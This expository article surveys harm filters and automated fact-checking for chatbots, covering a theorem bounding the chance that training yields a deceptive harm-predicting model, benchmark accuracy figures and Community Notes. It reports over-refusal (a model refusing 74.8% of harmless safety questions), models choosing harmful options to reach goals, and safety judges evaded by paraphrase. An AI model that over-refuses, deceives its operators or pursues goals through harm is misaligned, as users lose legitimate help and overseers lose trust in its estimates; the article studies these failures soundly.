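Because the filter compares giving an answer with withholding it, it doesn't count danger that exists anyway against the answer. But the framework assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. A refusal may harm someone who has just swallowed eight grams of paracetamol and asks what to do. Bengio and colleagues say that the right threshold needs separate analysis when withholding an answer carries its own risk.

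### What the 2026 proof covers

A harm filter is useless if the model that estimates harm deceives its operators. The 2026 paper's main theorem addresses this danger. It calls a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H above an acceptable total, compared with a system that never answered anything. The theorem limits the probability that training produces such a Predictor:

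P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Suppose we sort all the randomly initialised Predictors into groups with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

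The result depends on C and R being small, and nobody can calculate either directly. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the Predictor misjudged 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The mistakes might not be independent, since a single misunderstanding about vulnerable people could cause thousands of them.

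The argument for a small C is that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after its predictions are deployed. The Predictor learns only to explain a fixed set of data, so nothing in training directly favours one that steers events. The argument therefore excludes ordinary reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also requires that nobody has designed the dataset or starting assumptions to push the Predictor towards harm, and that the guardrail is adequate when the Predictor reasons perfectly from its data.

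Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also doesn't cover adversarial queries, hidden instructions in text, or the safety of agents that developers build around the Predictor. The guarantee measures danger by what the available evidence supports, so a hazard that the data don't reveal would not count.

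These exclusions cover most of the examples in this debate. The stalker is a case of human misuse, and a chatbot that sincerely recommends eight grams of paracetamol is making an honest mistake. The guardrail might catch both if the designer's definition of H includes them and the Predictor's estimates are good, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem is about deception by the Predictor itself, and ordinary fact-checkers and language-model judges come with no comparable proof. Lu and Bengio therefore present the Predictor as one layer of protection among several, alongside limits on permissions, independent checks and monitoring.

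### Why harm is harder to judge than falsity

Supporters of truth filters can reply that judging harm directly replaces a hard question with a harder one, because someone has to decide what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues leave that to designers and call it a "very difficult normative question". Bostrom mentions information that helps the police arrest a criminal, which harms the criminal but may still be good. A fact-checker can confirm that an address is correct without deciding who should be protected from whom.

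Experts disagree about harm even when they share a rating scale. Li and colleagues had three doctoral researchers rate answers to 173 high-risk questions, which took about an hour and a half per answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the raters scored 0.57 on overall harmfulness, 0.81 on whether someone could carry out the answer, and 0.77 on whether the answer added to public knowledge. Breaking harm into narrower questions raised agreement considerably. It also moved the task closer to fact-checking, because whether a procedure works is a factual question.

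Automated judges have more trouble. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) tested three small models as safety judges and found that they overestimated how often answers were dangerous by factors of 2.1 to 3.7, mainly by marking safe refusals as dangerous. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated areas such as finance, and better with explicit content such as violence. The judges could also change their verdict when researchers translated or paraphrased the same answer, so an attacker could use either method to evade them.

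A chatbot that reacts to vocabulary can wrongly block people trying to prevent a disaster, and can do so more often than it blocks people trying to cause one. Li and colleagues wrote 600 harmless questions about defence, detection or emergency response that reused alarming words from a set of hazardous questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, now an older model, refused 74.8% of the harmless questions and only 54.5% of the hazardous ones.

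In *ManagerBench* (2025), language models' ratings of which of two options was more harmful broadly matched people's. Many of the models still chose harmful options when these helped them reach a goal, even though they could recognise the harm. This is some evidence for leaving the judgement to a separate model that isn't pursuing the goal. But the benchmark stated the consequences of each option, and judging those is easier than predicting what an unknown user will do with an answer.

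Auditing a prediction is harder still. If the Predictor gives an answer a 1% chance of causing an injury and nobody gets hurt, the estimate could still be right, but so could an estimate of 0.1%. An auditor would need many similar cases to tell which estimate is right. Among 1,000 released answers, the auditor would expect to find about ten injuries if the risk is 1% and about one if it is 0.1%, provided someone traces each injury back to the chatbot. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the filter had released the answers it withheld.

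### Facts inside a harm estimate

A harm predictor still has to judge facts. To estimate the danger of the paracetamol answer, the Predictor must assess whether eight grams is toxic. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) makes this dependence explicit in how it scores advice. Its judge of physical harm receives facts about the real situation and treats them as true throughout, because advice can endanger someone even if the chatbot had no way to detect the danger. For example, a recommendation to contact an organisation may look kind and sensible until the judge is given the fact that going there could get the user arrested.

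Li and colleagues found that when the model Gemini 3.1 Pro rated executability directly, its agreement with the experts was 0.55. Agreement rose to 0.63 with searches and to 0.76 with both searches and the checklist. The full harm score takes six calls to a language model and six to ten web searches per answer. In technical subjects, judgements of harm that skip this work are much less accurate.

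Once a harm predictor has estimated how likely a claim is to be true, it can weigh the remaining uncertainty by what is at stake, whereas a truth filter that can't settle the claim has to fail open or fail closed. Suppose that the paracetamol answer carries a 5% risk of injury if eight grams is toxic and a 0.1% risk if it isn't, and that the risk without the answer is also 0.1%. Even if the Predictor assigns the two possibilities equal probability, the overall risk is 2.55% and the log-odds gain is about 3.3, so a filter with a threshold of 2 withholds the answer. With the same uncertainty about whether 52% of Nigerians live in urban areas, the filter can release the sentence, because an error would do little harm.

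This is an advantage over a rule that treats every undecided claim alike, but only if the Predictor's probabilities are well calibrated. If poor data led it to estimate a 10% chance that eight grams is toxic, the estimated risk would fall to 0.59%, the gain would fall to about 1.8, and the filter would release the dangerous dose.

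## The case for informing people instead of blocking

When a filter wrongly blocks an answer, the user usually sees only a refusal. Many professional fact-checkers would rather show people the answer with the evidence for or against it and let them decide. The paracetamol answer would then appear with a note under its second sentence, linking to the health service's leaflet.

The software could get the note wrong too, but the reader could open the leaflet, see the mistake and challenge it. The original text would remain visible even if the software had misread a source. Whether this is safer than a filter depends on what people do with the note.

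### What fact-checkers want from automation

Fact-checkers began testing chatbots soon after ChatGPT's release. *Can ChatGPT fact-check?* (Abels, 2023) describes how PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, tried ChatGPT on 40 claims its reporters had already rated. ChatGPT's ratings matched theirs half of the time, and it had trouble answering consistently and missed nuances. Models have improved greatly since then, but fact-checkers still want people to keep control.

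The British charity Full Fact has its own AI team, and its *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) treats AI as an aid to human fact checkers. The charity also objects to AI companies being the only judges of their own products, arguing in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that they "should not be marking their own homework". Full Fact's staff scored chatbots' answers by hand and found many of them accurate but some out of date. They also scored whether a chatbot admitted uncertainty, cited good sources and separated fact from opinion, all of which help a reader judge an answer without trusting the company.

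*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes an AI system that drafts corrections to posts about US elections. DiResta, who studies election rumours, still approves each draft because the system is at an early stage. A person can also find evidence that the bot can't. State and local government websites often block bots, and an election official may explain an incident in a Facebook post that people can read but the bot may be unable to retrieve.

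### How people respond to a fact-check

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested whether fact-checks written by a language model help people tell true news from false. The experiment, which *PNAS* published in 2024, had 2,159 participants in the United States. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no fact-checks, fact-checks written by humans, fact-checks written by ChatGPT 3.5, or a button that revealed ChatGPT's version. They measured

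discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

so someone who believed 70% of the true headlines and 40% of the false ones would score 30 points.

Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points. ChatGPT's fact-checks had no clear effect, with an estimated fall of 4.5 points and a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 10.0 to a rise of 0.9. The optional button made almost no difference. For sharing, human fact-checks produced a gain of 9 points and ChatGPT's produced none.

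ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, called four false and was unsure about the other 13. Belief in the true headlines that it called false fell by 13 points, and belief in the false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, counts "unsure" as a wrong answer and puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%, about the same as guessing. Human fact-checks helped mostly by making people more willing to believe true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely confirmed.

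He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, ran a similar test with a much better checker, based on GPT-5.1 with web search. In two experiments, 705 American adults rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each headline, and rated it again. The chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the version and the type of headline. The average changes in trust in the two experiments were:

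| | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **True headline** | +0.93 and +1.09 | −0.96 and −1.02 |
| **False headline** | −0.78 and −0.85 | +0.45 and +0.27 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict did about as much damage as a correct one did good. If p is the share of true headlines that the checker gets right, and undecided verdicts are left out, the first experiment's figures imply that the checks raise average trust in true headlines when

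0.93p > 0.96(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 51%. GPT-5.1 easily passed that level. ChatGPT 3.5 did not, since it got only three right out of the seven true headlines on which it reached a verdict. The experiments differ in other ways, but this probably explains much of the difference in their results.

The newer result may still be too favourable. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites such as Snopes, and the chatbots were told to cite such sites where possible, so human fact-checkers had often already checked the claims. Nobody has already checked a chatbot's new answer to a medical question. The experiments also had no comparison group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) did have a control group, whose beliefs moved 0.1 points towards accuracy, compared with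 0.35 points for people who received a language model's replies. Some of the improvement may therefore happen without AI.

The wrong verdicts also weaken the argument that readers can catch a checker's mistakes. Participants in He and colleagues' study could see the sources and ask as many questions as they liked, yet wrong verdicts still changed their trust. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues had found a similar weakness. Explanations helped their 80 crowdworkers except when the explanations were convincingly wrong. He and colleagues also gave some chatbots left-leaning sources and instructions and others right-leaning ones, and the verdicts changed participants' trust largely regardless of whether the chatbot shared their politics.

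A label has a weaker effect than a block, whether the verdict is right or wrong. If the checker wrongly rejects a true statement, readers trust it less but can still read it, whereas a filter would remove it. But if the checker correctly rejects the eight-gram dose, the dangerous sentence stays on the screen. Labels lower trust in false headlines by an average of less than one point out of five, and a drop that small would be poor protection against an overdose.

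### Warnings that people ignore

People can respond to a fact-check only if they read it. When DeVerna and colleagues made the checks optional, about half the participants opened nearly all of them, and the rest opened an average of 7.5 out of 40.

McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. They told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person submitted one of several sample questions and received a wrong answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. The researchers varied how conversational the assistant was and what help it offered for checking the answer:

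- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a verification button that people had to click before continuing
- the same kind of button, but optional
- nothing

People found the answers more credible when the assistant was more conversational. A warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer, which nearly half did when they had the choice. McVerry reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

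People who choose to check an answer may already be more suspicious than those who don't, so it is hard to separate the optional button's effect from any suspicion its users already had. The compulsory button avoids this problem. But every answer in the experiment was wrong, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The experiment can't show whether checking would help people keep trusting a correct answer.

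This is a warning for developers who attach a general caution to doubtful answers, as in the NeMo Guardrails configuration that marks answers with middling scores as potentially inaccurate. Such a caution is more like the icon than the button. Making people open the evidence before they continue may work better, but would become tiresome if done for every answer.

### AI-written notes on X

Community Notes, on the social network X, tests this approach on a much larger scale. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears under a post only if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to write notes, but human raters still decide which ones appear.

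*AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the think tank R Street of the first seven months of AI-written notes, found that 18.0% of them appeared under posts, compared with 8.9% of human notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared 1,614 notes from an AI writer that the researchers ran for three months with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. Ratings counted as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, and left-leaning raters did almost the same, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. These scores measure whether people found a note helpful, not whether it was accurate.

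X also runs its own AI note writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, explains its steps. The software collects posts that users have questioned and predicts which ones could earn a successful note. Versions of X's chatbot, Grok, then search for evidence and draft notes, and other models reject drafts that have weak sources or that raters are unlikely to approve. After submitting a note, the software monitors the first few ratings and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail. In four weeks of June 2026, it drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 appeared under posts. This automatic filtering applies to the corrections rather than the posts, so if the system wrongly rejects a draft, the post stays up without a note.

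DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that six accounts run by X wrote 55% of the corrective notes that users saw in September, though volunteers still had to approve them. About 9% of those accounts' notes succeeded, counting the ones they deleted.

Notes written by AI still have to wait for people to agree on them. Among notes that received a verdict, R Street found a median wait of 6.0 hours for those written by AI and 6.3 hours for those written by people. A tenth took nearly two days, and most notes never receive a verdict. According to DiResta, 88% of notes are waiting for more ratings. The post remains visible throughout, so the system fails open. A note can still limit the damage once it appears, and Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46% after a note went up. But a correction that arrives six hours later would be useless to someone who had already followed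 a chatbot's advice about a dose.

The requirement for agreement also blocks some good corrections. A rumour spread that routine changes in the Associated Press's vote counts for the Los Angeles mayoral election were evidence of fraud. The news agency, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed it, and both people and AI systems wrote notes. DiResta recounts that none of the notes got through the rating process.

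AI note writers tend to correct jokes that need no correction. R Street found that "note not needed" was the most common complaint among raters who marked AI notes as unhelpful, appearing in about half of those ratings. One note correctly identified the origin of a meme character, but the post was a joke. The note wasted raters' time, whereas a truth filter that made the same mistake could have removed the joke.

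### Confirming what is true

Community Notes also can't confirm true statements, which is what made human fact-checks so useful in the *PNAS* experiment. X's rules don't allow a note to appear if it says a post is accurate. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check in January and February 2026. Of the posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. Only 3.3% of all the posts had a visible note. Contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming that posts were accurate, even though none of these notes could appear.

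Warnings that mark only falsehoods can also mislead people about the claims they leave unmarked. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe headlines without warnings. A truth filter could have the same effect if users assume that every answer it lets through is true. A checker can avoid this by showing users whether claims are confirmed, refuted or undecided.

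Grok confirms true posts, usually within seconds, but only 30.4% of its answers in this sample named or linked to a source. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches, and about a tenth offered no evidence. Without a source, readers have little to check a verdict against. Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes, which is slower. The news site Indicator reports research showing that note requests, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch, although the launch may not have caused the decline.

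### When informing the reader doesn't help

A fact-check protects people best when the reader is the person at risk and wants to know the truth. It doesn't protect a stalker's former partner, because a note confirming the partner's address would only make the answer more useful to the stalker. When an AI agent pays an invoice without consulting anyone, nobody is there to read the fact-check. The agent's developer could make it show the evidence to a person and wait for approval, but that would block the payment until the person replied.

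## How often automated verdicts are right

Reported accuracy for automated fact-checking ranges from about 20% to 100%. Much of that range arises because the tests differ in the claims they use, the number of labels and whether they provide the evidence. Most tests also contain far more falsehoods than a chatbot's ordinary answers, which matters a great deal for a filter.

### Political claims

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 language models on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had already rated. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025. Each had to reproduce PolitiFact's rating on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or reply that it had too little information. The researchers scored the models by macro F1. For each rating,

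F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's uses of that rating that were correct, and R is the share of the claims deserving that rating that received it. Macro F1 is the average over the six ratings, and a perfect model scores 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o did much better with evidence:

| Evidence available to GPT-4o | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 27% |
| Web search | 0.76 | 77% |
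| Six summaries of PolitiFact articles | 0.90 | 86% |
| Web search and summaries | 0.92 | 92% |

Search did not help every model. The score of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 0.32 to 0.27 with search switched on, and the model gave a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers. Models with built-in reasoning scored only 0.06 higher on average than those without it.

The researchers go further than their experiment supports when they conclude that the main limit is access to the right information, not reasoning. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* repeats this conclusion. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the software placed the matching summary among the six 98% of the time, so the model could usually copy the answer. Web search made copying possible too, since 46% of GPT-4o's answers with search linked to the original PolitiFact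 article. The test is good evidence that a model can find and apply a professional's published verdict, but there won't be a published verdict on a chatbot's new answer.

The test is also too harsh in one way. With search and summaries, GPT-4o recognised only 64% of "Pants on Fire" claims, probably because it rated many of the others "False", but a filter would block claims with either rating. A more serious weakness is that the models rarely indicated that they lacked information when the matching summary was missing.

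### The AVeriTeC contests

Since 2024, researchers have competed to check real-world claims from the AVeriTeC dataset. A correct verdict earns credit only if the system also finds good enough evidence:

score = share of claims with a correct verdict and an evidence score above a threshold

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) reports that the winner of the first contest scored 63%, against 11% for the organisers' baseline. The 2025 winner scored 33%, but the two scores are not comparable. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that the organisers replaced a text-matching measure of evidence with one that uses a language model. They also required entrants to use openly available models that could run on a single graphics processor in under a minute per claim.

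The change of measure made a large difference to scores. According to results reprinted in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the winning system would have scored 41% under the old measure. A rival system, EFC, scored 49% under the old measure and 20% under the new one. In the 2026 contest, which used claims that combine images and text, the winner scored 54.55% and the baseline 11.36%, according to *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026).

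Scores are higher if only the verdict counts. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists results on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, where GPT-4o without a search system got 53.2% right and the best system, HerO, got 75.2%. In *CAAFC*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) count 305 refuted claims in their 500-claim AVeriTeC set, so a program that always answered "refuted" would score 61%. GPT-4o alone scored about 8 points below that baseline, and HerO scored about 14 points above it.

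Most fact-checked claims are false because human fact-checkers pick claims they already suspect. A system that leans towards "refuted" scores better in a contest that uses these claims, but as a filter on a chatbot's mostly true answers it would wrongly block many of them.

### Questions about the news

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, with six popular chatbots debunking false stories about three-quarters of the time on average. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, supplied 15 false stories that China, Iran and Russia, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true, and put all 30 to the chatbots, which had web access, in July 2026. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic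 monastery that Russia had shelled, and every chatbot rejected the premise.

Under the strict marking, an answer counted as a debunking only if it rejected the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France because it first presented the story as a magazine's reporting, and only in the sixth paragraph mentioned that it had found no official confirmation. The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, which NPR counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that search engines put above their links failed more often. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" responses gave useful context.

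NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, August 2026) reported that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time and seven Chinese ones 53% of the time, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. NewsGuard counted refusals as failures. In a safety filter, a checker's refusal would amount to a verdict of "not enough evidence", and the filter would let the output or action through if it fails open and block it if it fails closed.

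Full Fact's benchmark covers more ordinary questions. For ten weeks its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But several chatbots described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and a few gave inconsistent answers from day to day. The chatbots did worse when asked about fakes circulating online. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several gave misinformation about these fakes even after the charity had published its own checks.

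The propaganda audits test only whether a chatbot rejects false stories, so they can't show how often it rejects true ones. A chatbot that denied everything would do very well. ChatGPT 3.5 would have done very well too, although it confirmed few of the true headlines in the *PNAS* experiment.

### Where the errors enter

An overall score doesn't show which step went wrong. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) separated the steps by checking the same 293 claims twice with one small model, the nine-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. In one run, the system searched only evidence that human annotators had already selected, and in the other, all of Wikipedia or a large archive of web pages.

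| Claims | Accuracy with selected evidence | Accuracy with the full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, written from Wikipedia | 81.0% | 62.0% |
| FEVER 2.0, written to be difficult | 74.2% | 57.0% |
| AVeriTeC, from real fact-checks | 65.0% | 36.0% |

The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than this one, so the pattern matters more than the scores.

Finding evidence was harder in the full collections, but missing documents explain only part of the fall. On FEVER, the system was about as accurate as before on claims that Wikipedia could settle. It did much worse on claims that annotators had marked as lacking enough evidence, getting 6 of 34 right, down from 24. The selected evidence often contained nothing on the subject of those claims, so the model correctly abstained. When the full collection gave it pages on the right subject, it usually labeled the claim supported or refuted,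 although the pages didn't settle it. A developer's choice between failing open and failing closed makes little difference if the checker seldom abstains.

A version that chose its own searches made eight to eleven model calls per claim, compared with about one for the version that searched once, but any gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

Many errors occurred after the search. Using the selected evidence, the system misjudged 62 claims that the evidence could settle, and the model had the complete evidence for 56 of them. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that contradicts this and correctly concluded that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A safety rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

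Rules that require extra checks can do more harm than good. One rule required a second check whenever a claim seemed to report somebody's words. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered it because "states" can be a verb. Of the ten verdicts the rule withheld, seven had been correct.

Splitting text into claims can introduce errors before any search begins. Eldifrawi and colleagues illustrate this step by splitting "Earth is a blue, flat star" into the claims that Earth is blue, that it is a star and that it is round. Software that made the same mistake would mark the third claim as supported and never check the original claim that Earth is flat.

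Outdated sources are another problem. A month after Friedrich Merz became German chancellor, one AI assistant told the German broadcaster DW that Olaf Scholz held the office. A checker that relied on the same outdated page would confirm the mistake. The language of the sources also matters. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), another NewsGuard audit, found that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* found that chatbots relied heavily on English-language sources even for questions about news in other languages.

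Newer evidence can also lead to wrong verdicts. Eldifrawi and colleagues identify 57 claims in the AVeriTeC dataset whose evidence they consider outdated or incomplete. Their main example is the claim that the US Surgeon General "previously said" that masks don't stop the public catching coronavirus. The dataset labels it true, but three language models wrongly called it false when given a 2021 article explaining that officials had later reversed their advice. The dataset's label is correct because the claim is about what the Surgeon General had said earlier, which the reversal doesn't change. Jerome Adams, who held the post, had said almost exactly this on Twitter in February 2020.

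A model can also give different verdicts on the same request. Pavlíček and colleagues sent 293 requests to their model a second time, unchanged and with settings meant to remove randomness, and 20 verdicts came out differently. A filter built on that model might block an answer and later release the same one.

### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

Developers often use one language model to check another, or ask a model to check itself. Models learn from much of the same text, so a checker may have learned the same error as the model it checks. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, argue for outside checks for this reason.

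In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) gave GPT-4o 20 short clinical statements, half of them true. Its verdicts matched those of three pharmacists every time. The result is impressive, but the sample is small, and a checker with a true error rate of 14% would still get all 20 right about 5% of the time.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o to check its own advice to a woman who might be pregnant and was taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can seriously harm a fetus. The pharmacists thought she should stop the drug immediately. GPT-4o had told her in one place to stop after a positive pregnancy test and in another to stop immediately. It marked all 13 claims it found in the answer as true, and it missed the conflict even when separately asked to look for contradictions. Using a second model, OpenBioLLM-70B, didn't help, as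 it also marked 13 claims as true. This may be because the danger came from the conflict between two pieces of advice, while both models checked the claims one by one.

Zhou and colleagues compared their own system, SAFESHIELD, with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, running both on the same four-billion-parameter model. They used 400 answers, 64 of which contained made-up information. They measured AUC, the probability that a checker rates a randomly chosen answer with made-up information as more suspicious than a randomly chosen answer without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

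| Check | AUC |
|---|---|
| SAFESHIELD, comparing several answers to the same question | 0.723 |
| NeMo's fact-check, with ideal evidence | 0.651 |
| NeMo's fact-check, with evidence the model wrote itself | 0.579 |

NeMo's check was not much better than chance when the model supplied its own evidence. SAFESHIELD scored higher without consulting any evidence. It generates several more answers from the model and treats disagreement among them as a warning sign. This can catch a guess that changes each time, but not an error the model repeats, such as a wrong dose learned in training.

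Even SAFESHIELD's best F1 for finding the bad answers was only 0.427. If it caught 60% of them at that score, about two out of three of its warnings would be wrong. Both systems did better when answering from supplied passages. Each system's top three retrieved passages always included the right one, and 89.5% of SAFESHIELD's answers were faithful to the passages, compared with 82.0% of NeMo's.

A model's tendency to guess affects both writing and checking. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, instead of admitting that it didn't know. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave rates on the same measure of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and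 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

If those rates carried over to fact-checking, GPT-6.2 Astra would give wrong verdicts on 59 of every 100 claims it couldn't judge correctly, while Gemini 4 Argon would give wrong verdicts on four and abstain on the rest. The rates may not carry over, because the firm tests what models know from memory and a fact-checker can search. Still, a developer choosing a checker should consider this rate as well as accuracy, and has some reason to pick a model that guesses less than the model that wrote the text.

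Using several checkers only partly solves the problem. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical evidence on 215 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. On 26 of those claims, at least seven of the ten models concluded "not enough information". The researchers did not check whether the evidence was sufficient in this part of the study, so the models may sometimes have been right to abstain. But if ten checkers fail on the same claims, a majority vote among them is much less informative than a vote among ten independent checkers.

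### What accuracy means for a filter

Suppose a chatbot makes 10,000 claims, of which 5% are false, and a checker is right 90% of the time on both true and false claims. These rates are invented, but 90% would be a good result in most of the tests above. The checker would produce:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| **500 false claims** | 450 | 50 |
| **9,500 true claims** | 950 | 8,550 |

The filter removes nine-tenths of the falsehoods, and the share of false claims among those it passes falls from 5% to about 0.6%. But only 450 of its 1,400 flags are correct, or 32%. If b is the share of claims that are false, s the share of false claims that the checker flags and t the share of true claims that it passes, then

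share of flags that are correct = sb / (sb + (1 − t)(1 − b))

True claims are so common that even a small error rate on them can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. If the checker passed 99% of true claims instead of 90%, it would flag only 95 of them, and 83% of its flags would be correct. When a chatbot is usually right, flagging fewer true claims therefore improves the reliability of the flags far more than catching the last few false ones. Overall accuracy doesn't show how reliable the flags are. A program that passes every claim would be correct about 95% of the time, more often than the 90% checker, but it would catch no false claims.

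A checker misses more false claims when it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote them. Suppose it passes 200 of the 500 false claims for this reason and still catches 90% of the other 300. It would miss 230 false claims instead of 50. A benchmark of politicians' claims wouldn't reveal this, because the checking model didn't write them.

Long answers create a separate difficulty if one bad verdict blocks the whole text. Suppose an answer contains 20 true claims and the checker passes each true claim 98% of the time. If its errors are independent,

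chance of a false block = 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

so the filter would stop one in three entirely accurate answers. To bring that down to 5%, the checker would have to pass 99.74% of true claims. With the 90% checker from the first example, the filter would block 88% of accurate 20-claim answers.

In practice, errors tend to cluster. If a website is down, the checker may fail on every claim in one answer and on none in the next. If all 20 verdicts were always right or wrong together, the filter would block only 2% of accurate answers. Real systems will fall somewhere between that and the rate for independent errors. Splitting answers into more claims makes it harder for a dangerous claim to go unnoticed among true ones, but it also raises the risk of blocking an accurate answer.

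A filter that fails closed also blocks answers containing claims it cannot decide. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested older models on 61,514 claims in many languages and found that Mixtral 8x7B gave no verdict on 36.68% of them, while a small Llama model gave none on 10.36%. Even at the lower rate, nearly nine out of ten 20-claim answers would contain an undecided claim if undecided verdicts occurred independently. Some of these claims have no settled answer, so a better checker would still leave some undecided.

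### Checks built on logic

Some checks don't need a language model's opinion. A date in a report either matches the date in the file or it doesn't. Sigloch and Benzmüller built a system on this principle for reports on damaged medical devices. Before a language model writes anything, logical rules test whether the file contains enough information. One rule accepts either of two combinations:

(device type AND serial number AND category) OR (category AND damage description AND party)

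If the file satisfies neither, the system doesn't generate the text. After the system generates text, ordinary software compares dates, numbers and identifiers in the report with those in the file, and a separate model measures how closely the free text resembles the source material. The system caught more than 83% of fabrications in structured items such as dates and identifiers, and 72% of those in free text.

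The writer's false beliefs can have little effect on a verdict reached by exact matching, but the software must still find and recognise the right items in the report, which may explain some of the misses. Like any groundedness check, the comparison can't detect errors in the file itself.

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks apply logic to a chatbot's answers. A company supplies a document such as its leave policy, and a language model turns it into formal rules that staff can review. Suppose one rule is

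eligible for leave ⇔ full-time AND employed for at least 12 months

If the chatbot tells a full-time employee with eight months of service that they qualify, a language model translates the exchange into the same terms. A program called a solver then proves that the answer contradicts the rule, and it can identify which rule the answer breaks.

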